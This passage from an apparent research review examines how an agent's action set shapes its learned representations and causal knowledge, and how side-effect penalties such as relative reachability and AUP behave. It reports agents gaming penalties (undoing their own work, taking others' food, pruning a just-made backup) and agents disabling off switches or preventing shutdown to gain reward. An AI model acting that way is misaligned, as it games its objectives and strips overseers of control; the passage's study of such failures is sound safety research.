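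These results count against the idea that representations follow actions by default, at least in small models that learn from images. An inverse loss doesn't always make them do so, since the model of Ivashkov and colleagues also lost information about the arm. A better test, which none of these experiments includes, would train agents on reward or prediction alone, in one world but with different action sets, using a method that keeps the representations from collapsing.

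### When a new tool makes an encoder outdated

When an encoder does follow its agent's actions, it can become outdated as soon as the agent gets a new one. The argument is short:

1. Under the old action set, the world consists of an endogenous part s and an exogenous part e. If AC-State's training succeeds, φ depends only on s.
2. A new tool changes e and leaves s alone.
3. The representation is therefore the same after the agent uses the tool as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. So is everything computed from the representation, whether a prediction, a plan or a side-effect penalty.

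For example, suppose the file agent trains in a simulator where the disk never fails. It can do nothing, delete the primary or restore it from an archive, while a colleague adds and removes the backup at random. The backup is then exogenous, and the smallest encoder records only P. The agent then moves to the real disk and gets a tool for pruning the backup. Pruning puts the file at risk, so the coarsest valid model must now distinguish (1, 1) from (1, 0), but the encoder gives both states the same code. More data won't help if the engineers freeze the encoder and retrain only the parts of the agent that come after it.

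When the encoder is trained under the original tool set 1, the two copies always match, so it needs only two codes and could base them on the primary, the backup or both. Training therefore doesn't determine how it will represent (1, 0). Pruning will look the same as doing nothing if the encoder reads only the primary, and the same as deleting everything if it reads only the backup.

In the house experiment, the simulator lets an agent choose the camera's tilt, but Lamb and colleagues changed the tilt at random and did not include it among the actions that the model had to predict. AC-State discarded the tilt, as they intended. If the agent later gained control of the tilt, its encoder would have been trained to ignore it. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that is irrelevant to the training actions, and call this "a feature rather than a bug", which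 is reasonable if the agent's actions will never change.

The argument shows only that an encoder can lose the relevant information. Encoders trained by reconstruction may keep it, though they also keep the ticker. In Byrd and colleagues' design, the uncontrolled part may keep the information, but a planner or penalty that reads only the controlled part would still miss it. Ivashkov and colleagues' loss function has no clear effect on whether an encoder keeps information about an object that never moves during a run, such as a vase. Keeping it doesn't make prediction harder or help identify actions, so whether the encoder does so may be a matter of chance.

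An engineer can check for the problem before giving an agent a new tool. Starting from states where the tool should have an effect, the engineer uses the tool half the time and does nothing the other half. One classifier then predicts whether the tool was used based on the encoder's representations before and after, and another does the same with the raw observations. In the simulator example, the first classifier would be right only half the time, while the second could use whether the backup was still on the screen. Such a gap means that the encoder needs retraining on data that includes the new tool. If the engineer knows which tools the agent might get later, it would be safer to include them in the encoder's training from the start.

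## Checking for causal knowledge gained without acting

Most of what a large model knows about causes and effects comes from people's actions. A language model that has never deleted a file has still read many accounts by people who have deleted files. If such a model has tool set 1 in the file example, F is detailed enough for everything it can do, but the model probably already knows that a file without a backup is at risk.

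People also have causal knowledge that they didn't gain by acting, such as how the tides would change without the moon. If agents learn the effects of many actions they cannot take, a reviewer cannot infer their causal models from their tools.

### Actions nobody can perform

Cohen calls removing the moon a virtual action because it appears in a person's model of the world but no policy carries it out. His test for coarse models still works for a virtual action if someone can specify how it would change the detailed state. He leaves open which virtual actions a model should include, though he mentions the view that only physically possible ones are of interest.

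Virtual actions let us keep the mathematics of the action-relative view but make it less useful in practice. Suppose an agent with tool set 1 considers what would happen if someone pruned the backup. Adding this virtual action makes F invalid, just as adding the real tool does. The right level of detail therefore depends on the actions the agent considers as well as those it can take. Similarly, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a forecaster who never touches the file must know about the backup if engineers might delete it.

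An agent can consider an action and still predict its effects incorrectly. For example, it could imagine pruning the backup and wrongly conclude that this is harmless. To make a better prediction without trying the action, the agent has to learn about its effects from another source.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data can describe interventions. They are replying to a common argument that passive learning cannot teach causation because data collected without intervening contains only correlations. A scientific paper, for example, reports an experiment to readers who took no part in it. Text on the internet also contains many accounts of people changing something and seeing what happened, such as when fixing a program.

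To test this, they trained a neural network to imitate an expert. Each episode had a new set of causal links among five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed. It was then given a variable to maximize and chose the best intervention. During training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change for raising E, and the network chose its own interventions. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

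The network had therefore used a causal link that was missing from all its training data. It had learned from passive training how to experiment, but it found this link by experimenting, and further tests showed that just observing the variables at this stage was not enough. The expert could take the same actions as the network, so the result does not show that the network knew about actions it could not take.

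Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, the reward depended on an object's colour, shape or texture, and the model could change objects to find out which. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of these features mattered. The model could also solve games where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

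Text can also state causal facts directly. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-4 did much better than chance at deciding which of two quantities causes the other. The paper attributes this to regular patterns in how scientific writers describe causes, such as mentioning the order of events or the mechanism. These patterns match the world because the writers understand it.

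Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that predicting the next word can train a model in several kinds of causal prediction. For example, completing the sentence "I pruned the backup, and when the disk failed..." is practice in predicting the effects of an action. If a sentence begins with the lost file, the model may instead have to work out which action led to the loss.

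If these explanations are right, a language model's causal variables depend largely on the actions available to the people who wrote its training text. People write about backups because they can create, delete and restore them. The model may therefore contain information about many actions its own tools can't perform, but still lack information about how a particular company's storage system works if nobody has described it.

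Networks can also learn to estimate causal effects from simulated data. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a training method in which a program repeatedly draws a random structural causal model, generates observational data from it and simulates interventions. The network learns to predict the interventions' results from the observational data. It can then estimate effects in new data without anyone intervening. But its answers depend on the range of causal models the designers chose for training. Omar's original measurements of A and B fitted both directions of causation, so such a network could only answer with whichever direction its training favoured.

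Watching someone else's experiments can teach people less than doing them, even when the evidence is identical. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults four objects and a machine that switched on when the right ones were on it. One group chose which objects to test. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. When the machine switched on only with all the right objects on it at once, 69% of the first group identified them, compared with 45% of the second. People in a third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded.

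Lansdell's networks, by contrast, learned about as well from someone else's choices as from their own, as long as labels showed what had changed. So the human disadvantage may come from how people use evidence rather than a general limit on passive learning.

### Using causal knowledge in a new setting

Samiei and colleagues also gave the task to six language models, which chose their own tests. The table shows how often three of the models and the adults who chose their own tests identified both the right objects and the rule.

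| Learner | All the right objects needed | Any right object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| gpt-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The strongest model did better than the average adult, so a model trained largely on text can be good at discovering causes once it can act. This leaves open whether it can use causal knowledge it already has.

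*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a locked door and seven levers. In each attempt, the model moved two levers and then tried the door. It had 30 attempts to find all three solutions. In a second experiment, the prompt also gave the three solutions to an earlier puzzle, which had the same causal structure but levers in different places. For example, one lever in each puzzle might unlock three others, any of which would release the door.

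| Learner | Average attempts without the earlier puzzle | Average attempts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |

Only the improvements for humans and Gemini were statistically significant. People also found their first solution faster. Any gains for the models came only after they had found one solution in the new puzzle, even though the relevant causal structure was in their prompt from the start.

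The people had explored earlier puzzles themselves, while the models only read the solutions, so the difference in their results may be partly due to acting rather than reading. Gemini also had less room to improve, and newer models may do better. Even so, the experiment shows why a tester should not assume that an agent will apply everything it knows.

### What models learn from video

Video offers a different test because it can show the world changing without any record of who did what. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They then froze it and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arm's movements.

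The system then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Given pictures of the goal and two intermediate steps, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Another system, trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

This is strong evidence that an encoder can keep information useful for actions it was never trained on. But Assran and colleagues note that the original video model's predictions do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions. Predicting those effects required the robot recordings. The internet videos also showed many people handling objects, so the encoder's training data did include actions.

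Researchers can test video-generating models on interventions directly. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 319 pairs of prompts about driving or robot arms. The prompts in each pair shared a starting photograph and differed in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerated gently or hard. Neither mentioned the outcome. An AI judge assessed whether the two videos differed in the right way.

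The best model, Grok Imagine, scored 51.7% on this paired test. Scores for single videos could be much higher. HunyuanVideo-1.5 produced physically plausible motion in 64.4% of its videos, but only 12.2% of its pairs passed the corresponding paired test. When the prompts differed in an object's mass, which was not visible in the photograph, the models produced the right difference in outcome only 7.4% of the time.

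*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine openly available video models with a simulator on chains of events such as falling dominoes. Each intervention deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and the simulator gave the correct result. The models rarely produced the changes in motion that the intervention should have caused. They also often disturbed motion that should have stayed the same, and the best scores for preserving it were only about 0.25 to 0.30 out of 1.

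However, poor videos don't prove that a model lacks causal knowledge. In 90 videos that Li and colleagues examined in detail, 84.4% of the earliest failures were more basic ones, in which either the scene did not stay consistent or an expected event did not happen. Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt raised the average score for showing the right events from 0.193 to 0.325, but the score for motion in the right place at the right time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Much of the difficulty is in producing the video, even when the model has been told what should happen.

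### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is a deeper challenge to the action-relative view. It holds that the structure of the environment determines which summaries are useful, so different agents should arrive at similar ones. The reasoning is that most details of one part of the world have little influence on distant parts. The exact positions of gas molecules soon stop mattering elsewhere, but the gas's temperature continues to matter. An agent making predictions from a distance should therefore find temperature useful, whatever actions it can take.

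Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are observations of two parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

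Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. An observer can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation, and Alice's is also natural. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent can then be worked out from Bob's. In the exact case, the argument is short:

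1. Fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always equal Alice's latent, and so each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies.
3. Alice's latent therefore has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. It must therefore be possible to work out Alice's latent from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

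The theorem also has an approximate version. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats this. The two batches nearly always give the same answer unless the coin is almost fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's answer, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

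Wentworth and Lorell cite babies' ability to learn new words from a handful of examples as evidence that minds converge. Learning this quickly suggests that babies have already picked out the likely meanings. Researchers also find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and different networks often develop similar representations.

This evidence does not clearly separate the environment's influence from that of actions. People have similar bodies and can do similar things, so their shared concepts could come from either. Many neural networks learn from text and pictures that people made, which may be why they share human concepts. Convergence is also incomplete. In the lever experiment, people did equally well on both types of causal structure, but GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one type and only two-thirds of the other.

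The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of the observations and about how to divide them into X₁ and X₂, which agents with different sensors might not do. Natural latents also do not always exist. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent can be calculated from Bob's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain far more detail. He could track every molecule in the gas without using the idea of temperature, even though his model contains enough information to calculate it.

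### Where the two views conflict

A variable can be a natural latent without being a valid causal variable, because the first depends on the probabilities of observations and the second on interventions. Suppose two users each try to open the file today. F can be inferred from either result, and once F is known, neither result gives any more information about the other. F is therefore a natural latent for these observations under all three tool sets. But under tool sets 2 and 3, F is not a valid causal variable for predicting whether the file opens next month.

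An agent's actions can also change which natural latents exist. Suppose one inspector checks for the primary copy and another for the backup. Under tool set 1 the copies always match, so either check reveals whether the file is stored, which makes whether the file is stored a natural latent.

With tool set 2, the agent can also reach the state (1, 0). A natural latent would have to be the same in (1, 1) and (1, 0), because the first inspector can't tell them apart. It would also have to be the same in (1, 0) and (0, 0), because the second inspector can't tell those apart, so it would never vary. But the two checks are still related, because the backup never exists without the primary, and a constant can't explain that relationship. So there is no longer a natural latent once the agent has the pruning tool and sometimes uses it.

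If the agent rarely prunes, the old latent remains almost natural. Suppose that both copies exist 49.5% of the time, neither exists 49.5% of the time, and only the primary exists 1% of the time. Checking the backup then reduces uncertainty about the primary from about one bit to about 0.07 bits. A single variable for "the file is stored" would look like a good summary, but it would hide the risk of pruning. Average-case measures of a coarse model's error can hide risks in the same way.

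The two views are compatible if the environment has several useful abstractions and an agent's actions determine which ones it needs. For example, F is easy to learn from users' experience, and the state of the backup is easy to learn from storage records. An agent that can only delete both copies needs just one of these variables, while an agent that can prune needs both. An agent's actions can also create or destroy some of the available abstractions.

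The views differ on what an agent will learn beyond its needs. If the backup appears in many records, the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that an agent with tool set 1 may well represent it anyway, while on the action-relative view the agent has no reason to.

Which of them holds may depend on the training objective. AC-State discarded the camera's tilt in the house experiment, although the tilt affected the whole image. Wentworth and Lorell expect convergence mainly in systems that have to predict some observations from others with limited capacity, or that need to be robust to errors in individual inputs. AC-State only had to identify actions. A model trained to predict text or video is closer to the systems they describe.

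### Testing for knowledge and its use

A reviewer therefore has to find out what a particular agent knows about actions it lacks, and whether it uses this knowledge when it acts. The file example suggests a test:

1. List the actions that the agent might gain, as well as those that other people or programs might take.
2. Ask the agent for predictions in pairs that differ in only one action. For example, how likely is the file to open next month if both copies stay in place, and how likely is it if someone prunes the backup?
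3. Include pairs where the action should make no difference, such as pruning one of two identical backups. Change the names and details so that the agent can't rely on a familiar description.
4. Give a fresh copy of the agent the new tool in a simulator, along with a task where the best choice depends on the same prediction. Do not mention the risk.

The paired questions matter because an agent can answer a single question almost correctly and still miss a causal effect. The correct answers in step 2 are 1 and 0.9. An agent that answered 0.95 both times would be off by only 0.05 each time, but would have missed the effect of pruning entirely. The pairs in step 3 catch the opposite mistake of treating every deletion as dangerous. Step 4 needs a fresh copy because questions about the backup might remind the agent to protect it.

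The reviewer can measure how much the agent's knowledge affects its choices by varying the stakes. Suppose the agent loses 100 points if the file is lost, and pruning the backup frees storage worth s points. If pruning creates a 10% risk of losing the file during a one-month task, the expected loss is 10 points, so pruning is worthwhile only when s is above 10. An agent that correctly states the 10% risk but starts pruning when s reaches 3 is acting as if the risk were 3%.

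The reviewer can investigate the cause by doubling the penalty for losing the file. If the agent still starts pruning at 3 points, the penalty is not affecting its choice. If it now starts at 6, it takes the loss into account but either underestimates the risk when acting or gives the file too little weight.

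## Choosing a side-effect penalty and the variables it reads

An agent may know that pruning a backup is risky and do it anyway, because its reward does not depend on the backup. A side-effect penalty gives it a reason to hold back. When the agent reaches state s, its reward becomes

r − β · d(φ(s); φ(s′)),

where φ picks out the variables that the penalty uses. The designer has to choose the baseline state s′, the measure of deviation d and the variables φ, and then set the weight β. Most published formulas leave φ out because they assume that the penalty can use the full state. That is reasonable in a small simulation, but a real agent's encoder may have discarded the very part of the world that the agent damages.

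### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the state the agent started in. But the world also changes on its own, and this baseline penalizes those changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the customer's food away. Agents learned to do this with two of the three deviation measures tested. Similarly, if a colleague deliberately pruned a backup to free up space, an agent with tool set 3 would have a reason to restore it.

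An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the dish anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline may give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another of the simulations, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty for having saved it. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. The file agent could do the same if it started without a backup and earned a one-time reward for making one. It would copy the primary, collect the reward and then prune the new backup.

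Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Each change counts only once, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it. This also removes the incentive to clean up. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If wind through the open door would break a vase, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. They consider the problem unsolved, since designers want an agent to undo the disruption it caused along the way but not the result of its task.

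A stepwise comparison also has to account for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a simulator predicts what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline if the agent did nothing from now on. The penalty then compares the two futures.

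All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. It is for the file agent, but Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. An expert could write a safer default, such as following the road, but Lindner and colleagues note that writing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

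### Where the action set enters

A state-distance penalty adds up the differences between the actual state and the baseline:

d(s; s′) = Σᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a proposal of this kind that uses billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The action set does not appear in the formula and matters only indirectly, by determining which states the agent can produce and what doing nothing means. State distance therefore does not distinguish permanent changes from temporary ones, so wedging a box in a corner counts the same as sliding it an equal distance across an open floor.

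Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures what the agent can no longer do. Let N be the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where the maximum is over all the agent's policies. This is 1 if the agent is already in y, γ if it can get there for certain in one step, and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

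d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The action set enters through the policies, which can use only the agent's own actions.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces reachable states with achievable rewards. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not include anything that people actually want. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could earn after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. With a weight λ in place of β, the agent's reward is

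r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here the action set affects the penalty through Qᵢ, which is calculated as if the agent will make the best use of its actions from then on. Naiff and Goel call AUP and relative reachability "indexical" because they measure changes in the agent's own abilities.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP with one auxiliary reward for each state, but it penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains too because an agent that expects to be shut down can earn more of almost any reward by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so. Krakovna and colleagues found support for this choice in experiments with an inaction baseline, where agents penalized only for losses disabled an off switch and agents penalized for any change did not. However, a penalty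 on gains also discourages improvements that people want.

Turner and colleagues argue that arbitrary auxiliary rewards can protect things they weren't chosen to protect, because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. A sample of goals is therefore enough to detect such an action. In one of their small grid worlds, five randomly generated rewards were enough.

### Penalizing the lost backup

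Suppose an agent with tool set 2 prunes the backup. The state becomes (1, 0), whereas doing nothing would have left it at (1, 1). The table compares the two states immediately after the tool has run. It uses γ = 0.9 and leaves out disk failures for now.

| Target state (P, B) | Reachability after doing nothing | Reachability after pruning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
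| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The total loss is 1 and there are four states, so the penalty is 0.25.

If the penalty uses the coarse variable F instead, there are only two states. Pruning and doing nothing both leave F = 1, so pruning makes no state harder to reach and its penalty is 0, whereas on (P, B) it is nonzero. Deleting both copies gets a penalty of 0.475 on (P, B) and 0.5 on F, so a reviewer who tested the coarse penalty only on this more obvious deletion would think it worked.

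The action set also affects the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent can break either of two vases. With the same discount, the penalty for breaking a vase is 0.475, because the agent can no longer reach the state where both vases are whole or the state where only the other one is broken. The penalty for pruning is smaller because the agent could never delete the primary alone, so it does not lose access to the state (0, 1).

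The penalty also depends on which states the designer counts. If they leave out (0, 1) as impossible, the penalty for pruning rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The gap grows with the number of files. With ten files and no discounting, the penalty for pruning one backup is still 0.33 if the designer counts only reachable states, but 0.019 if they count every combination of P and B. In the second case, they would have to make β about 18 times as large to get the same effect.

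AUP can detect the lost backup even if the auxiliary reward has nothing to do with backups. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each month the file opens, and disk failures now count. If the agent does nothing, it can keep the file forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it prunes, the file survives each month with probability 0.9, so the highest value it can get is 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. The penalty before multiplying by λ is (10 − 4.74) / 10, or about 0.53.

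However, this calculation needs a model that includes the backup. With the coarse model "Y = F", both values are 10 and the penalty is 0. A value function learned from experience could give a penalty in between. If its only inputs are F and the agent's action, it can learn that more files disappear in months when the agent prunes, but not that the risk continues in later months. The penalty would then be at most 0.1.

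Rollouts have a similar effect on relative reachability. Suppose the deviation measure uses only F, but the simulator also tracks the backup. In the simulated months after pruning, F drops to 0 once the disk fails. With a discount of 0.9 again, Krakovna and colleagues' rollout formula gives pruning a penalty of about 0.24. If the simulator also tracks only F, the penalty goes back to 0. Anyone reviewing an agent therefore has to check the variables in the simulator as well as those in the deviation measure.

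A penalty can also be coarse even when its states are detailed. In a large environment an agent can rarely return to exactly the same state, so Krakovna and colleagues also define a version that gives partial credit for getting close. A state at distance δ from the target gets credit e^(−δ), so an exact match gets 1. If the designer's distance measure leaves out the backup, (1, 0) counts as an exact match for (1, 1) and pruning incurs no penalty, even though the penalty has access to all four states.

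Once pruning incurs a penalty, the weight β determines whether the agent prunes. If pruning frees up storage worth s points, an agent with the 0.25 penalty prunes whenever s exceeds 0.25β. Designers often start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm, because the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be narrow.

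### Too many variables

Adding variables to a penalty can expose damage it would otherwise miss, but nearly every action affects nearly everything to some tiny degree. Arbital's *Low impact*, an online article on the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that if a penalty counts the variables an agent affects, a sufficiently detailed model gives every action the same maximum penalty, so the penalty makes no difference to what the agent does. A system might therefore behave well while its causal model is simple and stop behaving well once it learns more physics.

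Measuring the size of each change does not solve the problem in a chaotic environment. Even a slight hand movement alters next year's weather, so the world after any action differs greatly from the world after no action. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent either to do nothing or, if the penalty has a lower weight, to cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't separate that damage from ordinary chaos. Coarser variables help only partly, since changes in the weather affect them too. More capable agents might also change their own representations, and the designer would then no longer control the level of detail.

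It may be better to compare probabilities instead of individual histories. An ordinary action leads to different weather than doing nothing, but the probability of a hurricane stays about the same. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way, though SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds, already used a related idea to score agents after they had acted.

### The SafeLife experiments

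In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built these worlds from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells to build patterns in marked squares or to remove red cells. Fragile green patterns are often in the way, and the task reward does not depend on them. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those in a world without the agent. Because the patterns keep changing, the score averages both worlds over 1,000 time steps. Wainwright and Eckersley say it would be cheating to train an agent with a penalty that singles out green cells, since the point is to see whether it avoids side effects that nobody has listed.

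Relative reachability is hard to use here. The worlds have billions of states, and in those with random events, the agent almost never visits the same state twice. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used AUP instead, with an encoder to produce the auxiliary reward:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An encoder trained by reconstruction compresses each recorded image into a single number.
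3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. For a million steps, the agent learns how high it can push the number from different situations.
4. For another 3.9 million steps, the agent learns its real task, with a penalty for any action that changes how high it could push the number.

Another version tested had no trained encoder, and its auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. The table shows side effects relative to an agent that learned the same task with no penalty.

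| Task | Side effects with the encoder | Task reward with the encoder | Side effects with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Little improvement |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | No improvement |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than with the encoder |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | 52% |

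A state-distance penalty, which increased with the number of cells that differed from the start, did better than AUP on side effects in the tasks with few random events. But the agent earned less reward under it, and in the last task usually earned none. AUP had the advantage of penalizing the agent only lightly for pushing crates, because the agent could put them back.

These were good results for 2020, when most tests of side-effect penalties used grids with a few dozen states. Only the auxiliary reward was computed from the single number, though. The value function, which predicted how high the agent could push that number, took the game itself as input, so the experiments don't show that one number can summarize everything a penalty needs. Similarly, in the file example, an auxiliary reward for opening the file leads to a penalty for pruning, even though the reward isn't defined in terms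 of backups. Green cells could have affected the penalty in the same way, even if the encoder didn't record them. Turner and colleagues did not examine what the number represented.

The comparison with random weights is also hard to interpret. The encoder did better on every task, which suggests its structure helped. But random weights still removed about half the side effects on the last task, so a penalty can sometimes work with almost any auxiliary reward.

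Turner and colleagues also varied the size of the encoder's output, using 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Bigger outputs usually led to more side effects, whereas one would expect fewer if the small encoder had been missing important information. The agent probably found the more complicated rewards harder to learn and so estimated the penalty less accurately. When every episode had a new level, however, an output of 16 numbers could greatly reduce side effects without lowering the reward. The one-number encoder may have been too small for so much variety. Size therefore changed both how much information the reward contained and how well the agent could learn it, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

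Another limit is that, in the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The agent's actions also stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show how an old encoder would perform with a new action.

Later work has mostly not addressed these questions directly. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a separate "safe" agent in SafeLife and then penalized other agents for choosing differently from it. A safe agent trained on one task worked on others without more training. But the safe agent learned from SafeLife's own side-effect signal, so it did not have to discover which changes mattered. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply AUP's formula to language-model agents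 but replace the value functions with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. A direct test of the representation would compare encoders that retain the green cells with encoders that discard them, keeping the rest of the method fixed.

### Finding out why a penalty is zero

When an agent does damage and the penalty stays at zero, a reviewer needs to know why, because the remedies differ.

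The encoder may have merged the states before and after the damage, as F does with (1, 1) and (1, 0). To check this, the reviewer can compute the penalty twice for the same act, once on the full state and once on the agent's representation. If only the full state gives a positive penalty, the agent needs a better encoder. A larger β won't help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

If the penalty is also zero on the full state, the rewards used to compute it may not depend on the damaged thing. Suppose an AUP agent's only auxiliary reward is for answering emails. It can answer just as many after pruning the backup, so the penalty is zero however well the agent represents the backup. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later, which has the same weakness if no task on the designer's list needs the backup. The remedy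 is to add a reward or task that depends on the backup.

An action may also reduce other people's options while leaving the agent's own intact. For example, an agent might be able to lock users out of their storage and let them back in. Relative reachability without discounting gives the lockout a penalty of zero because the agent can reverse it at any time. The users cannot reverse it, and they may need a file today. *Be Considerate* (2021) observes that earlier penalties concern the agent's own ability to complete tasks, and considers the effects on other agents. A reviewer could do something similar by computing reachability with the users' actions in place of the agent's. During the lockout, the users have no action that opens their files, so the reachability of those files falls to zero for them. This calculation requires a model of what the users can do, which is often harder to get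 than a list of the agent's tools.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) makes the same criticism of AUP and future-task penalties, and measures harm by what happens to the person affected. In its simulated world, an agent has two steps left to bring someone a drink, but the water is poisoned. If the agent spends one step on its own work, nobody is harmed yet, but it no longer has time to replace the water and serve the drink. This delay gets a perfect grade of 1 when judged by its immediate effect, but 0.2 when judged by the help that is still possible. The problem of representation arises again because the agent makes these judgments from a short summary of each situation. Balogh shows that the summary becomes unreliable in worlds where it leaves out something relevant, such as a limited supply of water.

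### Who decides which variables matter

Each of these remedies relies on somebody knowing that the backup, or the user's access to it, is important, which is Yudkowsky's objection. A general penalty spares designers from listing every bad side effect, but they still have to decide which variables the agent should leave alone, a question Arbital calls "value-laden". In this view, the list of important variables is as complicated as human values, and a small mistake in it could be disastrous.

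Purely physical measures don't avoid the problem. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that slightly disturbs the Earth's orbit, which will move the planets a long way over a billion years. If the penalty depends on how much mass moves and how far, the penalty for killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the more ordinary example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the toxic reaction still gets the smaller penalty.

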